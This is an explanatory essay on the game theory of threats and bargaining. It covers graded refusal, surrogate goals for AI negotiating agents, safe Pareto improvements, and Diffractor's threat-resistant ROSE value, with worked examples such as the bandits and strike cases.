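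Honest disagreement about fairness also wastes surplus. Suppose Alice believes that 4 is a fair price for Share, which would leave Bob with 6, and Bob sincerely asks for a price of 5. She should accept with probability just under 2/3. The rest of the time he Builds and they lose a surplus of 6, though neither has tried to exploit the other. Alice could revise her idea of fairness after a few such failures, but if Bob knew that she would, he would have a reason to exaggerate what he considers fair.

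She also has to know how much Wreck would hurt Bob. If Wreck would leave him with 3 instead of -1, and she still paid with probability 0.76, he would expect about 7.9 from the threat and would make it. A target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs has to go back to always refusing.

### The threatener can choose a policy too

Alice's policies work only if Bob adjusts to them. He could instead commit to threatening her whatever her policy is, hoping she will adjust to him. Each cell below gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's, assuming that he demands 7.5 and that they reach the plain bargain when he makes no threat.

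| | Bob threatens only if it pays | Bob always threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Alice always pays | 0.5, 9.5 | 0.5, 9.5 |
| Alice uses graded refusal | 3, 7 | -2, just under 7 |
| Alice never pays | 3, 7 | -10, -1 |

If Bob always threatens, Alice does best by always paying. If Alice never pays, Bob does best by threatening only when it is profitable. Both combinations are equilibria with a joint payoff of 10, so neither is more efficient. Each player wants to commit and have the other adapt, so choosing policies is another game of Chicken.

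*Factors of extortion scenarios* finds the same symmetry even between agents that can read each other's source code. The target might refuse, and the threatener, predicting this, might not make the threat. But the threatener might just as plausibly commit to carrying out the threat, and the target, predicting this, might give in. Being better at prediction doesn't clearly help either. If only one side can predict the other, the side that can't may have the advantage, because its opponent can see its commitments and has to respond to them.

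The table also shows a weakness of graded refusal. If Alice pays with probability 0.76, Bob expects 6.98 from a threat, so he loses almost nothing by always threatening, while her payoff falls from 3 to -2. Even a 1 per cent chance that she is someone who always pays makes the threat worth trying. To deter a Bob who puts that chance at 10 per cent, she would have to lower her probability of paying to about 0.73.

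Both sides may also commit at the same time. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the two people don't meet and each gets 0. Each assistant is a program that can read the other's code. If each person thinks the other has probably sent a program that yields to firm demands, each will send one that always insists on its owner's favourite slot, and they will not meet.

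Defenders of refusal reply that Alice need not care who committed first. She can act on the policy she would have chosen before Bob did anything, so he gains nothing by being quick. They add that she can treat a messenger that won't back down as she would treat the person who sent it. If a boulder rolls towards her by chance, she should get out of the way, but if someone rolled it to make her move, moving will encourage people to roll more. This reply depends on her being able to tell whether the boulder was rolled deliberately.

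DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that updatelessness can prevent commitments that overlook obvious contingencies. But he argues that agents still have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's, and that either side can ignore the order of events as easily as the other. He expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but thinks the usual arguments do not justify much confidence in this.

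A better reply is to find something that breaks the symmetry between threateners and targets. Extortion destroys value when it fails, so people who don't know which role they will have are given a reason to oppose it. Targets can also support each other and punish threateners. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that an updateless agent might refuse to extort anyone if it thinks that others will decide as it does and that it could equally well have been a target. However, each target may leave punishment to the others, and an agent that is confident of always being the threatener has little reason to oppose extortion.

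Yudkowsky also expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to coordinate. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* disputes this and suggests that updateless agents may coordinate worse than other agents in complex environments, partly because they hold on to their initial beliefs. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues that even arbitrarily capable agents might make incompatible demands, because they might start from different beliefs or reason differently with limited computing power. Alice and Bob therefore can't work out which of the two equilibria to expect through intelligence alone.

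### Surrogate goals

Other researchers have tried to make failed threats less harmful without settling who should give in. Suppose Alice lets an AI agent negotiate for her. She could give it a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that she does not share, so that Bob can threaten that goal instead of something she values.

For example, Alice could make her agent care as much about Bob's burning 5 units of his own money as it does about Wreck. If Bob Builds and burns 5, he ends with -1, the same as after Wreck, but Alice gets 0 instead of -10. Her agent is equally likely to pay under either threat, so Bob loses nothing by switching. If the agent pays 7.5 with probability 0.76 and Bob always threatens, the switch raises Alice's expected payoff from about -2 to about 0.4.

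This arrangement depends on Bob believing that the agent cares equally about both threats. Burning the money also has to be as bad for him as Wreck, including any reluctance he feels about hurting Alice, or he may threaten more often than before. Even then, he may choose Wreck, since he is indifferent between the two threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) suggests making the agent slightly less willing to yield to the original threat, but this could backfire if the threatener fails to notice the surrogate goal.

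The researchers tested whether language models could follow such a goal in 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money it would have spent spreading the rumours. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

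Simply telling the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) gave the closest match. A three-step method did almost as well. The model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat, and then responded to the translation in a fresh context that didn't include the fact that the original threat was harmless.

The researchers also checked 1,216 situations where a model could stop money from being burned but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the model's choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. An agent that wasted its owner's money to stop strangers from burning their own would be a poor negotiator, so the three-step method looks better overall.

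These results show that a model can treat two threats alike, which is only part of what surrogate goals require. The experiments used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and allowed them only to give in or refuse. The researchers had to adjust their prompts because some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless ones. They also did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and threaten that goal instead.

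Even with a perfect surrogate goal, Bob's demand is as profitable as before. Whenever Alice's agent yields, she still gives up 7.5, compared with 5 in the plain bargain. Oesterheld and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a threatener has no reason to resist a method that does not harm him.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of *safe Pareto improvements*, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They considered people who let representatives play a game for them and asked whether the people could change their instructions so that nobody would be worse off, however the representatives played. Such a change is "safe" because nobody has to estimate how the original game would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, under certain assumptions, finding one is NP-complete, so no known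 method is fast for every large game.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to a coin toss, because each expects to do better without one. But suppose the second driver also has the option Concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose it, since swerving is always better, but the drivers can use it to set up a better game. They first commit to actions and payments that produce the payoffs in the last column, and then each writes down "dare" or "swerve".

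| What they choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | -9, -9 | -2, -2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first driver writes "dare", for example, the second Concedes and the first pays 3, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so no outcome is worse for either driver. The incentives are halved but keep the same proportions. Daring against someone who swerves now gains 1 instead of 2, and daring against someone who dares loses 5 instead of 10.

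The argument assumes that people will play the new game as they would have played the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this as a formal assumption about games with the same structure and no strictly dominated actions. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative is better whatever the other players do. The assumption is plausible for players who care only about expected payoffs. It could fail for people who are frightened by a payoff of -9 but not by one of -2, since they might dare more often in the new game.

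The same idea applies to someone choosing which game other people will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) shows that this person can sometimes tell that one game will turn out better than another without predicting how people will play either one.

Without Concede, the drivers could not use payments to improve this version of Chicken, because every outcome except a crash has the largest possible total, 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling a security to an outsider. The drivers commit to always playing an outcome worth 6 and to paying the outsider 24 if both write "dare", so each still gets -9 in that case. An outsider who thinks each will write "dare" with probability 1/6 should pay up to 24/36, or 2/3, and the drivers keep this money whatever happens.

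A game may have several safe improvements, and players can disagree about which to use. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made improvements more common and larger, but also tended to make this choice harder, since players could then disagree about how to divide the gains.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for players who do have beliefs about each other and act through programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default plan and a list of outcomes it would accept if the defaults clashed. If both programs list the same improvement, they play it. In the meeting example, they could replace every clash with slot 3, giving both people 1 instead of 0. A player might worry that willingness to renegotiate would weaken its position, so the proof assumes that players do not expect others to punish that willingness.

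Under similar assumptions, they prove that each player will be willing to renegotiate at least up to the lowest payoff that player could get in any efficient outcome. How much this guarantees Alice depends on how much she can pay. If she has only 12, her worst efficient outcome is to pay all of it for Share, which leaves her with -4. Bob's worst is to Share for nothing, which leaves him with 2. Both payoffs are better than the -10 and -1 they would get from Wreck. If Alice could pay any amount, some efficient outcomes would be even worse for her than Wreck, so the guarantee would not protect her.

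## The ROSE value: a bargaining solution that ignores the power to destroy

To use graded refusal against Bob, Alice needs a standard of fairness that does not reward him for being able to Wreck the field. Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on decision theory on the forum LessWrong, proposed the *ROSE value* as such a standard. In the field example it gives Alice 6 and Bob 4, so she pays him 2 to Share. The result is the same whether or not he can Wreck.

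### The threat-resistance axiom

Diffractor listed the properties that a good solution should have, and the most distinctive is *threat resistance*. This axiom requires that if every player in a game is given buttons that destroy other players' payoffs, the solution stays the same however much the buttons can destroy. Pressing a button doesn't reduce the player's own payoff, and a player can press it alongside any move. The buttons can differ in strength, so a solution can't satisfy the axiom just because the players' threats cancel out.

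The coco value fails this test because it raises Bob's payoff by half of any damage he could do without hurting himself. In an earlier post, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor blamed one of the coco value's axioms, which says that gaining another action never hurts a player.

This axiom rewards threats. Suppose Bob can only Wreck, and Alice has a button that would replace Wreck with the coco outcome, which gives her 0.5 and him 9.5. She would press it, since she would otherwise get -10. Now suppose Bob can also Build or Share. Under the axiom, he must still get at least 9.5. But Alice could reasonably refuse to pay Bob when he could Build instead, even if she would pay him when Wrecking the field was his only option.

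Chicken also shows why the axiom is doubtful. If one driver's car has never had a steering wheel, the other driver has to swerve. Adding a wheel would give the first driver another option but make them worse off, because the other driver could then ask them to swerve some of the time.

### Looking for a fallback without threats

A simpler remedy is to assume that Bob does whatever is best for himself if the talks fail, and then split the surplus equally. This gives the plain bargain, with 3 for Alice and 7 for Bob. Diffractor rejected this rule because it is not *continuous*, meaning a tiny change in the payoffs can cause a large change in the settlement.

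For example, suppose Bob could also dig a quarry that would leave Alice with -6. If the quarry is worth 3.99 to him, he would rather Build, and they settle on 3 for Alice and 7 for Bob. If it is worth 4.01, he would rather dig, and they settle on almost 0 and 10. Alice loses about 3 because of a change of 0.02 in the value of a quarry that Bob never digs. Buttons that don't affect Bob's own payoff cause the same difficulty, because the slightest preference for pressing one would decide what happens if the talks fail.

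The earlier post suggested using a *correlated equilibrium* as the disagreement point, where the players follow a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, and neither would gain by departing from it. If bargaining failed, each player would therefore want to carry out its part of the fallback, whereas Bob would not want to carry out Wreck. Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

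But a game can have many correlated equilibria. In one equilibrium of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, for example, the first driver always dares and the second always swerves. In another, the roles are reversed, and in a third, a coin toss decides who dares. All three give the largest possible joint total, 6, so there is no surplus left to split. The settlement could be (5, 1), (1, 5) or (3, 3), depending on which equilibrium the drivers use as their fallback.

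Choosing a disagreement point is harder with more players, because a group's strength depends on whether the outsiders work together, fight each other or act alone. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives a three-player example in which no agreement is stable if groups judge their prospects by Nash equilibria. Stability would require payoffs of at least 8 for each of the first two players and 15 for the third, but any outcome that gives the first two players 8 each leaves the third with at most 5. The paper instead suggests a disagreement point that does not involve threats. Each player's disagreement payoff would be the best it can get if the others respond in the Pareto-optimal way that is worst for it.

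A reader of Diffractor's earlier post questioned whether harmful fallbacks are so unreasonable. A driver who chooses a policy in advance might well choose to go straight if the talks fail, since this makes the other driver more likely to yield. The reader added that an equilibrium fallback gives players a reason to change their preferences before they bargain, to shift the equilibrium in their favour.

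### The case where Alice can only pay

Diffractor then turned to the simplest setting, in which Bob can act and Alice can only pay him. The field example has this form. Here, five axioms leave only one solution:

- Each player gets at least its maximin payoff.
- The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- Giving Bob an action that only duplicates something he could already do changes nothing.
- Bob never loses by gaining an action.
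- Giving Bob costless buttons that destroy either player's payoff, including his own, changes nothing.

Diffractor rejected the fourth axiom for games in general. It is more plausible here because Alice has no moves of her own, so she can't respond to Bob's new options by demanding that he use them.

Under these axioms, Bob gets exactly what his favourite action would give him without any payment, and Alice gets the rest of the largest joint total. In the field example, Bob gets the 4 that he could earn by Building, and Alice gets 10 − 4 = 6. The proof starts with an easier game and changes it into the original one:

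1. Suppose Bob has only two actions, Share, which gives (8, 2), and a new action called Settle, which gives (6, 4). Bob can guarantee himself 4 by Settling. Alice is sure of at least 6, the lower of her two payoffs. The largest joint total is 10, so they must get exactly 6 and 4.
2. Give Bob the buttons. By threat resistance, they still get 6 and 4.
3. Let Bob Build and Wreck as well. Building has the same result as Settling and destroying 6 of Alice's payoff. Wrecking has the same result as Settling and destroying 16 of her payoff and 5 of his own. Both actions duplicate something he could already do, so the solution stays the same.
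4. Take away Settle and the buttons. Bob has lost actions, so he can't get more than 4, but he can still guarantee himself 4 by Building. He therefore gets 4, and since the outcome is Pareto optimal, Alice gets 6.

Bob is left with his original three actions, so 6 and 4 is the only solution that satisfies the axioms. Removing Wreck or making it more harmful would not affect the argument.

However, the third step treats Building as a way of destroying Alice's payoff, even though Bob would have Built if he had never spoken to her. Under these axioms, Bob can't gain by threatening to withhold a benefit, just as he can't gain by threatening a harm, so Alice keeps the entire surplus. If Share were worth 1,000 to her instead of 8, Bob would get 503 in the plain bargain but still only 4 under the ROSE value.

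### The baker's objection

One reader raised this problem with the example of an honest baker. Bob has already baked a loaf, and his only choices are to give it to Alice or throw it away. Throwing it away earns him nothing, so under the ROSE value Alice has to pay him only a cent, and a baker who expected this price would have no reason to bake.

The same reader suggested that Bob could phone Alice before baking. If the ingredients cost $1 and she knows she will want the loaf, she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is an even chance she will want it, she can commit to paying $1.01 either way, or $2.02 only if she wants it. The arrangement is more complicated if she might want the loaf a little or a lot, because the average payment still has to be $1.01 and she would like to pay less than her share in each case.

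An advance agreement therefore covers Bob's costs but leaves him a profit of one cent. He would do better with other customers, because being able to sell to them would raise what he could earn without Alice. The ROSE value protects Alice from paying for Bob's power to harm her, but in this setting it also stops Bob from sharing in the gains from an ordinary sale.

### The two-player formula

Diffractor extended the solution to games in which both players can act. Suppose player 1 commits to a move, possibly a random mixture of its actions. Player 2 could choose the response that is best for itself, but player 1 can pay it to choose the one that produces the largest joint total. The most player 1 can keep is this total minus what player 2 would have got from its own best response. Diffractor calls this amount the surplus that player 1 can extract.

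Write *x* for the most that player 1 can extract with any move, *y* for the most that player 2 can extract, and *m* for the largest joint total in the whole game. The ROSE values are:

Player 1's payoff = ½*m* + ½(*x* − *y*)

Player 2's payoff = ½*m* + ½(*y* − *x*)

The coco formula has the same form, but it replaces *x* − *y* with the difference between the players' payoffs in a hostile contest. In the field example, Alice can extract 10 − 4 = 6. Bob can extract only his own payoff, which is at most 4, because Alice can't respond to his move except by paying. Alice therefore gets 5 + ½(6 − 4) = 6, as before.

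The formula also shows why a costless button is useless. Suppose Alice had a button that would destroy 30 of Bob's payoff. Pressing it would lower the largest joint total from 10 to -20 and the most Bob could get for himself from 4 to -26. The difference would still be 6, so she could extract no more than before. Under the coco value, the same button would gain her 15.

The formula gives each player's ROSE value as the average of its payoffs in two *initiative games*, which differ in who moves first. If player 1 moves first, it can secure *x* by paying player 2 to cooperate. Player 2 then offers to guarantee player 1 the same *x* if they both switch to the best joint outcome, with player 2 keeping the remaining *m* − *x*. If player 2 moves first, it gets *y* and player 1 gets *m* − *y*.

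This average can produce a more familiar price if each player can insist on a price. Suppose a seller values an item at $5 and a buyer values it at $13, and a sale requires both to agree on a price. The seller would insist on $13 when moving first and the buyer would insist on $5, so the ROSE price is $9. But if we describe the sale as the seller deciding whether to hand over the item and the buyer only being able to pay, as in the field example, the price is $5. The solution therefore depends on whether naming a price counts as a move in the game.

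Diffractor also had to decide how the player who moves second would respond. That player could adopt a policy for responding, the first player could adopt a policy for dealing with such policies, and so on without end. At higher levels, each player tends towards a policy of hurting the other as much as possible unless the other gives in. Diffractor stopped at the lowest level, where the second player chooses its best response. This assumes that the second player makes no threats, much as subgame perfection does, and doesn't explain what would stop a real Bob from committing himself.

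The second player sees the probabilities the first player chose but not the resulting action. A game by Alex Mennen shows why this matters. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Alice wins 1 from Bob if they match and loses 1 to him if they don't. She can also pass and win 0.5 from him. If the second player could see the first player's action, Alice would win 0.5 when moving first and 1 when moving second. Bob would then lose 0.75 averaged over the two orders, even though he could limit his average loss to 0.5 by tossing a coin whose result Alice can't see.

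### The link to graded refusal

The ROSE value also has a disagreement point. Each player works out what the other would get by moving second in the initiative game and treats that as the other's fair payoff. Each then uses graded refusal, the rule described in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, to keep the other from getting more. They split any remaining surplus equally, which gives the ROSE values. In the field example, the fair payoffs are 6 for Alice and 4 for Bob, which already add up to 10.

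Alice could use 4 as Bob's fair payoff when deciding how to answer his demands. If he demanded 7.5 and threatened to Wreck, she would pay with probability just under 0.48, compared with 0.76 when she took the plain bargain as fair. If he demanded more than 2 and would otherwise only Build, she would always refuse, because Building already gives him 4 and any chance of a higher price would reward him for asking. By this standard, she would turn down the price of 5 that Nash's 1950 solution recommends.

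### More players, and a bomb

For games with more than two players, Diffractor first tried to copy the method used for the coco value by treating each group and its opponents as two large players, finding the ROSE value between them, and using Shapley's averages to divide the results. But this method could leave a player with less than it could guarantee itself.

In Diffractor's example, a bomb in a house will explode unless someone puts a dollar into it. The bomb counts as a player that gets 0 if it explodes and -1 if it doesn't, before any payment. Each housemate gets 0 if it explodes and a much larger payoff if it doesn't. The bomb can guarantee itself 0, so the housemates need to pay it a full dollar. But the method gives the bomb a value of -1/3 if there are two housemates and -0.8 if there are nine, so it would receive less than a dollar and the house would blow up.

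The problem arises because whichever of the two opposing groups includes the bomb has to pay the dollar. Adding the bomb to a group therefore usually makes that group 1 worse off, and Shapley's method attributes this loss to the bomb.

Diffractor's repair puts all the players in a random order and works backwards. The last player would do what is best for itself after the others had moved. The player before it takes into account what it would have to give up to win the last player's cooperation, and so on back to the first. The group then grows from the first player to the last, and each new member keeps the increase in what the group can secure. A player's ROSE (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) value is its average payoff over all possible orders.

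With two players, the procedure gives the same result as the formula. With more than two, each player gets at least its maximin payoff in every order. Diffractor also proved that no player gets more than the highest payoff it could receive in the game without payments. The bomb's maximin payoff and its highest payoff are both 0, so it gets exactly 0 and the housemates pay the full dollar.

### What remains unproved

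Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is threat-resistant, continuous and Pareto optimal for any number of players, and that it treats identical players equally. But the proof that no other solution meets the axioms covers only games in which one player can only pay. Diffractor later adapted the proof to two active players, but was not satisfied with it because it needed less obvious axioms.

The theory is also incomplete when players cannot pay each other. It then needs an exchange rate between the players' utilities at which their ROSE values add up to something they can achieve. Diffractor proved that such a rate exists for any solution that meets six conditions, but the ROSE value fails one of them. That condition requires players whose own payoffs have zero weight at the chosen rate, but who can still help others, to receive something for their help. Under the ROSE value, the others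 give them only the minimum needed, and this shrinks to zero. Diffractor hoped to repair the proof.

Where the ROSE method gives an answer, it can reduce the effect of a bad disagreement point. Suppose two people share a ticket worth 10 to whoever uses it. They can't sell it or pay each other, so they bargain over the odds of a lottery for it. If each would lose 1 by failing to agree, both Nash's 1950 solution and the ROSE method give them even odds. If the first person would lose 9 and the second still 1, Nash's solution cuts the first person's chance to one in ten, while the ROSE method keeps the odds even. A disagreement point affects the ROSE result only if it limits how much a player could demand before the other would walk away. When people can pay each other freely, the disagreement point always sets such a limit, and both methods give the players equal gains.

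Some of these bargaining problems have several ROSE solutions, and one of Diffractor's examples has three. Each is at least as good for both players as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite outcome, but the players may still disagree about which to choose. Diffractor suggested bargaining again over the remaining solutions, expecting each round to leave less to argue about. A reader objected that a stubborn player could threaten everything to win even a small remaining difference. Diffractor replied that the other player could at least prevent the stubborn player from gaining by this. However, Diffractor had not proved that repeated bargaining would work.

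### Harm that depends on the other player's choice

The threat-resistance axiom covers only buttons that do the same damage whatever the other player does. A player can still gain from an action whose damage occurs only if the other player makes a particular choice. In the following game, player 1 chooses N or T and player 2 chooses a or b. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 picks a | Player 2 picks b |
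|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks N | 0, 6 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 picks T | 0, -10 | 4, 1 |

Without T, player 2 picks a, and both the ROSE and coco values are (0, 6). T gives player 1 nothing it couldn't get from N, and its only effect is to punish player 2 for picking a.

But when player 1 moves first, T lets it extract a surplus. Once player 1 has chosen T, the largest joint total is 5 and the most player 2 can get is 1, so player 1 can extract 4. With N, it could extract nothing. Player 2 can still extract 6 when it moves first, and the largest joint total in the game is still 6. Player 1's ROSE value is therefore 3 + ½(4 − 6) = 2, and player 2's is 4. The coco value rewards T more, with 4.5 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2.

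If player 2's payoff from a under T were -1000 instead of -10, neither solution would change, because player 2 already prefers b once player 1 has chosen T. If player 1 could press a button that took 1000 from player 2 whatever player 2 did, without lowering its own payoff, player 1's coco value would rise by 500 and its ROSE value would stay the same.

Diffractor acknowledged this weakness and so called the property threat resistance instead of threat immunity. Someone who makes a conditional threat gains in proportion to what the threat secures for them, not the harm it would do. If both players had the most effective threats of this kind, each would get its favourite outcome when moving first, and the final payoffs would be roughly the average of the two. Diffractor had suggested that neither player would try to extort the other at the lowest level of the initiative games, where the second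 player chooses its best response. T shows that the first player can still extort the second at this level.

In a later comment, Diffractor announced a possible solution to the problem, then found that it was also vulnerable to conditional threats. An update to the comment described a different candidate that "provably evades the conditional-threat issue" but still needed a lot of work. As of September 2025, Diffractor's page listed no published version of it. ProgramCrafter (2024), in *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions*, proposed two variations on the ROSE value, one that averages over sequences of decisions and one in which transfers lose some of their value. Neither was designed to deal with conditional threats, and the post received no answers.

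Another reader doubted that a bargaining solution should resist all such threats. Guarding gold also makes one of a thief's options much worse. The game above describes this case if T means guarding the gold, a means stealing it, and b means leaving it alone. The owner gets 4 from keeping the gold, and the thief gets 6 from stealing it if nobody guards it. Under the ROSE value, being able to guard the gold raises the owner's payoff from 0 to 2. A solution that gave no weight to conditional threats would leave the owner with nothing.

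## Can payoffs alone separate a threat from an offer?

An owner who guards gold from a thief can have the same payoffs as a player who punishes someone for a harmless choice. Most people would judge the two differently, but a bargaining rule based only on payoffs can't distinguish them. The same problem arises with ordinary offers.

### Two stories with one payoff table

Suppose Bob wants Alice to sign a paper giving him a right of way across her garden. Signing would cost her 4 and is worth 12 to him. In the first case, Alice has 20 and Bob has 30, and he says he will give her 10 if she signs. In the second, Alice has 30 and Bob has 20, and he says he will take 10 from her unless she signs. If Bob does what he says, the final holdings are the same in both cases: Alice has 26 and Bob has 32 if she signs, and Alice has 20 and Bob has 30 if she doesn't.

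| Alice's choice | Bob in the first story | Bob in the second story | Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | Gives 10 | Takes nothing | 26, 32 |
| Signs | Gives nothing | Takes 10 | 16, 42 |
| Refuses | Gives 10 | Takes nothing | 30, 20 |
| Refuses | Gives nothing | Takes 10 | 20, 30 |

The two stories have identical results in every row. If Bob keeps his word, Alice ends with 26 by signing and 20 by refusing. Once she has signed, Bob would be 10 richer in either story if he broke his word, in one by keeping the money he promised her and in the other by taking the money he promised to leave. If she refuses, he does best by keeping his word. By Schelling's definitions, Bob therefore makes a promise and a warning in both stories, but no threat.

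A rule that uses only this table must give the same answer for both stories. The coco value, for example, gives Alice 24 and Bob 34. In the first story, each of them gains 4. In the second, Alice loses 6 and Bob gains 14. Recording gains and losses instead of final wealth would not help, because the two tables would then differ only by a constant for each player. Nash's solution, the coco value and the ROSE value are all designed so that adding a constant to a player's payoffs just shifts that player's result by the same constant.

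The stories differ in who had the 10 before Bob spoke. We can record this by marking the last row as the default in the first story and the third row as the default in the second. We have to choose the default using outside information, such as property law or what the two of them have done in the past. We can't choose it by asking what Bob would do if he were unable to bargain, because in both stories he would do whatever made him richest, which leads to the last row.

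In online discussions of decision theory, some participants have looked for a strategic test that needs no default. One proposal calls a demand extortion if the target would have done best by visibly committing beforehand to refuse it, and the proposer knows this. A child who screams in a shop until a parent buys a toy fits the definition, since the child would have no reason to scream at a parent who never gave in. A housemate who has always done all the cleaning and now says she will stop unless the other does half also fits, since the other would have done best by making it clear that he would never clean. So does a woman who would kick and shout if someone grabbed her purse, because a thief who was plainly committed to ignoring the kicks might meet less resistance. The definition doesn't mention ownership, so it doesn't distinguish the woman defending her own purse from the child demanding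 a toy that isn't his.

### Taking and destroying

When Bob takes 10 from Alice, their joint total stays the same, because he gains what she loses. If he instead threatens to burn 10 of her money unless she signs, and does so when she refuses, they end with 20 each, and their total is 10 lower than if he had left her alone. Changing their starting wealth would not remove this loss, because it would add the same amount to a given player's payoff in every row. A rule based on payoffs can therefore be used to distinguish burning from taking.

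In the field example, suppose Bob has a new option, Steal, in which he Builds and takes 10 from Alice, leaving her with -10 and him with 14. Steal harms her exactly as much as Wreck does.

| What Bob can do besides Build and Share | Coco value (Alice, Bob) | ROSE value (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 3, 7 | 6, 4 |
| Wreck | 0.5, 9.5 | 6, 4 |
| Steal | -7, 17 | -4, 14 |

The ROSE value gives Bob nothing for being able to Wreck the field, but it gives him the full 10 for being able to Steal. When he can Steal, Bob can guarantee himself 14 whatever Alice does, so any solution that gives each player at least their maximin payoff must give him at least 14. A bargaining rule that keeps Bob from profiting from theft would have to drop that requirement or take into account that the money is not his.

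An innocent proposal can also have the same payoffs as a threat to destroy something, even though destruction isn't a transfer. Suppose Alice and Bob each have 20, Alice has lost another 10, and Bob knows where it is. He will tell her only if she signs. If she signs, they end with 26 and 32, and if she refuses, they end with 20 each. The payoffs are the same as in the burning story. The lower total shows that Bob is prepared to let 10 go to waste, but not whether he would be destroying something Alice has or withholding a favour. If the waste also lowers Bob's payoff, as Wreck does, the same payoffs can describe a seller who passes up a profitable sale to hold out for a higher price.

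### Demands backed by profitable harm

One reply to the relabelling argument is that the second story contains no threat, at least under the strategic definition that some decision theorists use to decide which demands to refuse. Bob would take Alice's money anyway, so refusing him would not remove his reason for taking it.

Suppose bandits come to a village whose harvest is worth 10. A raid would ruin 3 of the harvest and leave the farmers with nothing. The bandits would take the other 7 but lose 2 in wounds and effort, for a net gain of 5. They demand 6 as tribute. The farmers would be making a mistake if they refused, because the bandits prefer a raid to going home. Handing over 6 is also safe, because the remaining 4 is not worth a raid. The bandits would take only 1 and lose 2.

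If raiding cost the bandits 8 instead of 2, they would lose 1 by raiding, and the same demand would be a threat that the farmers could discourage by refusing. The farmers therefore need to know the bandits' costs, and all bandits have a reason to look eager to fight. Suppose a fraction *p* of those who demand tribute would profit from a raid and the rest would go home if refused. Paying leaves the farmers with 4, and refusing leaves them with 10(1 − *p*) on average, so they should refuse only if *p* is below 60 per cent, which is a more complicated policy than never giving in to threats.

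The strategic definition is useful for deciding when to refuse, but many people would still say that the bandits coerced the farmers. The farmers had a right to the whole harvest and handed over 6 only because armed men left them no better choice. Their agreement doesn't give the bandits a legitimate claim to the grain, and the bandits' willingness to raid makes the farmers' position worse. The strategic definition also has the odd consequence that a new law fining raiders 6 would turn the same demand from a warning into a threat, because raiding would become unprofitable.

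Under a related definition, an actor is making a threat only if they wouldn't do the harmful thing to a target who didn't mind it. A company that knocks down a house because the shortest road runs through it is not threatening the owner, but it is if it would normally build around the house and chooses to go through it because the owner can be made to pay. The bandits would take the grain even if the farmers had no use for it, so they aren't making a threat under this definition either.

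### Five cases compared

The table below applies four tests to five proposals. The commitment test is whether the speaker would rather not act after a refusal. The default test is whether refusing leaves the target worse off than if there had been no proposal. The contrivance test is whether the act would occur if threats were impossible. The last column shows how much the speaker gains from the power to act under the ROSE value, which ignores the power to destroy.

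| Proposal | Commitment | Worse than default | Contrived | Destruction ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robber who would rather run than shoot demands a wallet | Threat | Threat | Threat | Earns nothing |
| Workers will strike unless their pay rises | Threat | Threat if the default is work at the old wage | Threat, unless they could earn as much elsewhere | Earns nothing |
| A lender will repossess a house unless the borrower pays | Warning | Threat only if the default is keeping the house without paying | Warning | Earns what the lender would gain from the house |
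| Bandits who profit from raiding demand tribute | Warning | Threat if the default is an untouched harvest | Warning | Earns what the bandits would gain from the raid |
| A player vows to reject unfair splits | Threat | Not a threat if the default is no deal | Threat, but so is most haggling | Depends on whether a vow counts as a move |

The tests give the same result for the robber only because of what we have assumed about him. If shooting a victim who resists would lower his chance of arrest, he has the same incentives as the bandits, and his demand counts as a warning under the commitment test. He then needs a believable promise not to shoot after getting the wallet more than he needs a believable threat.

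The tests give different results for the strike because the parties can disagree about the default. Suppose the workers produce 100, their wage is 50 and the effort costs them 20, so they get 30 and the employer gets 50. A strike gives them 0 and the employer -10. The coco value gives the workers 45, a raise of 15, because the strike hurts the employer more. The ROSE value gives them 30 and no raise, if the employer can only pay and the workers can always continue at the old wage. If the old wage lapses with their contract, the ROSE value gives them 0, meaning a wage of 20 that just covers their effort. A rule that protects Alice from Wreck can therefore leave workers without any bargaining power from withholding their labour.

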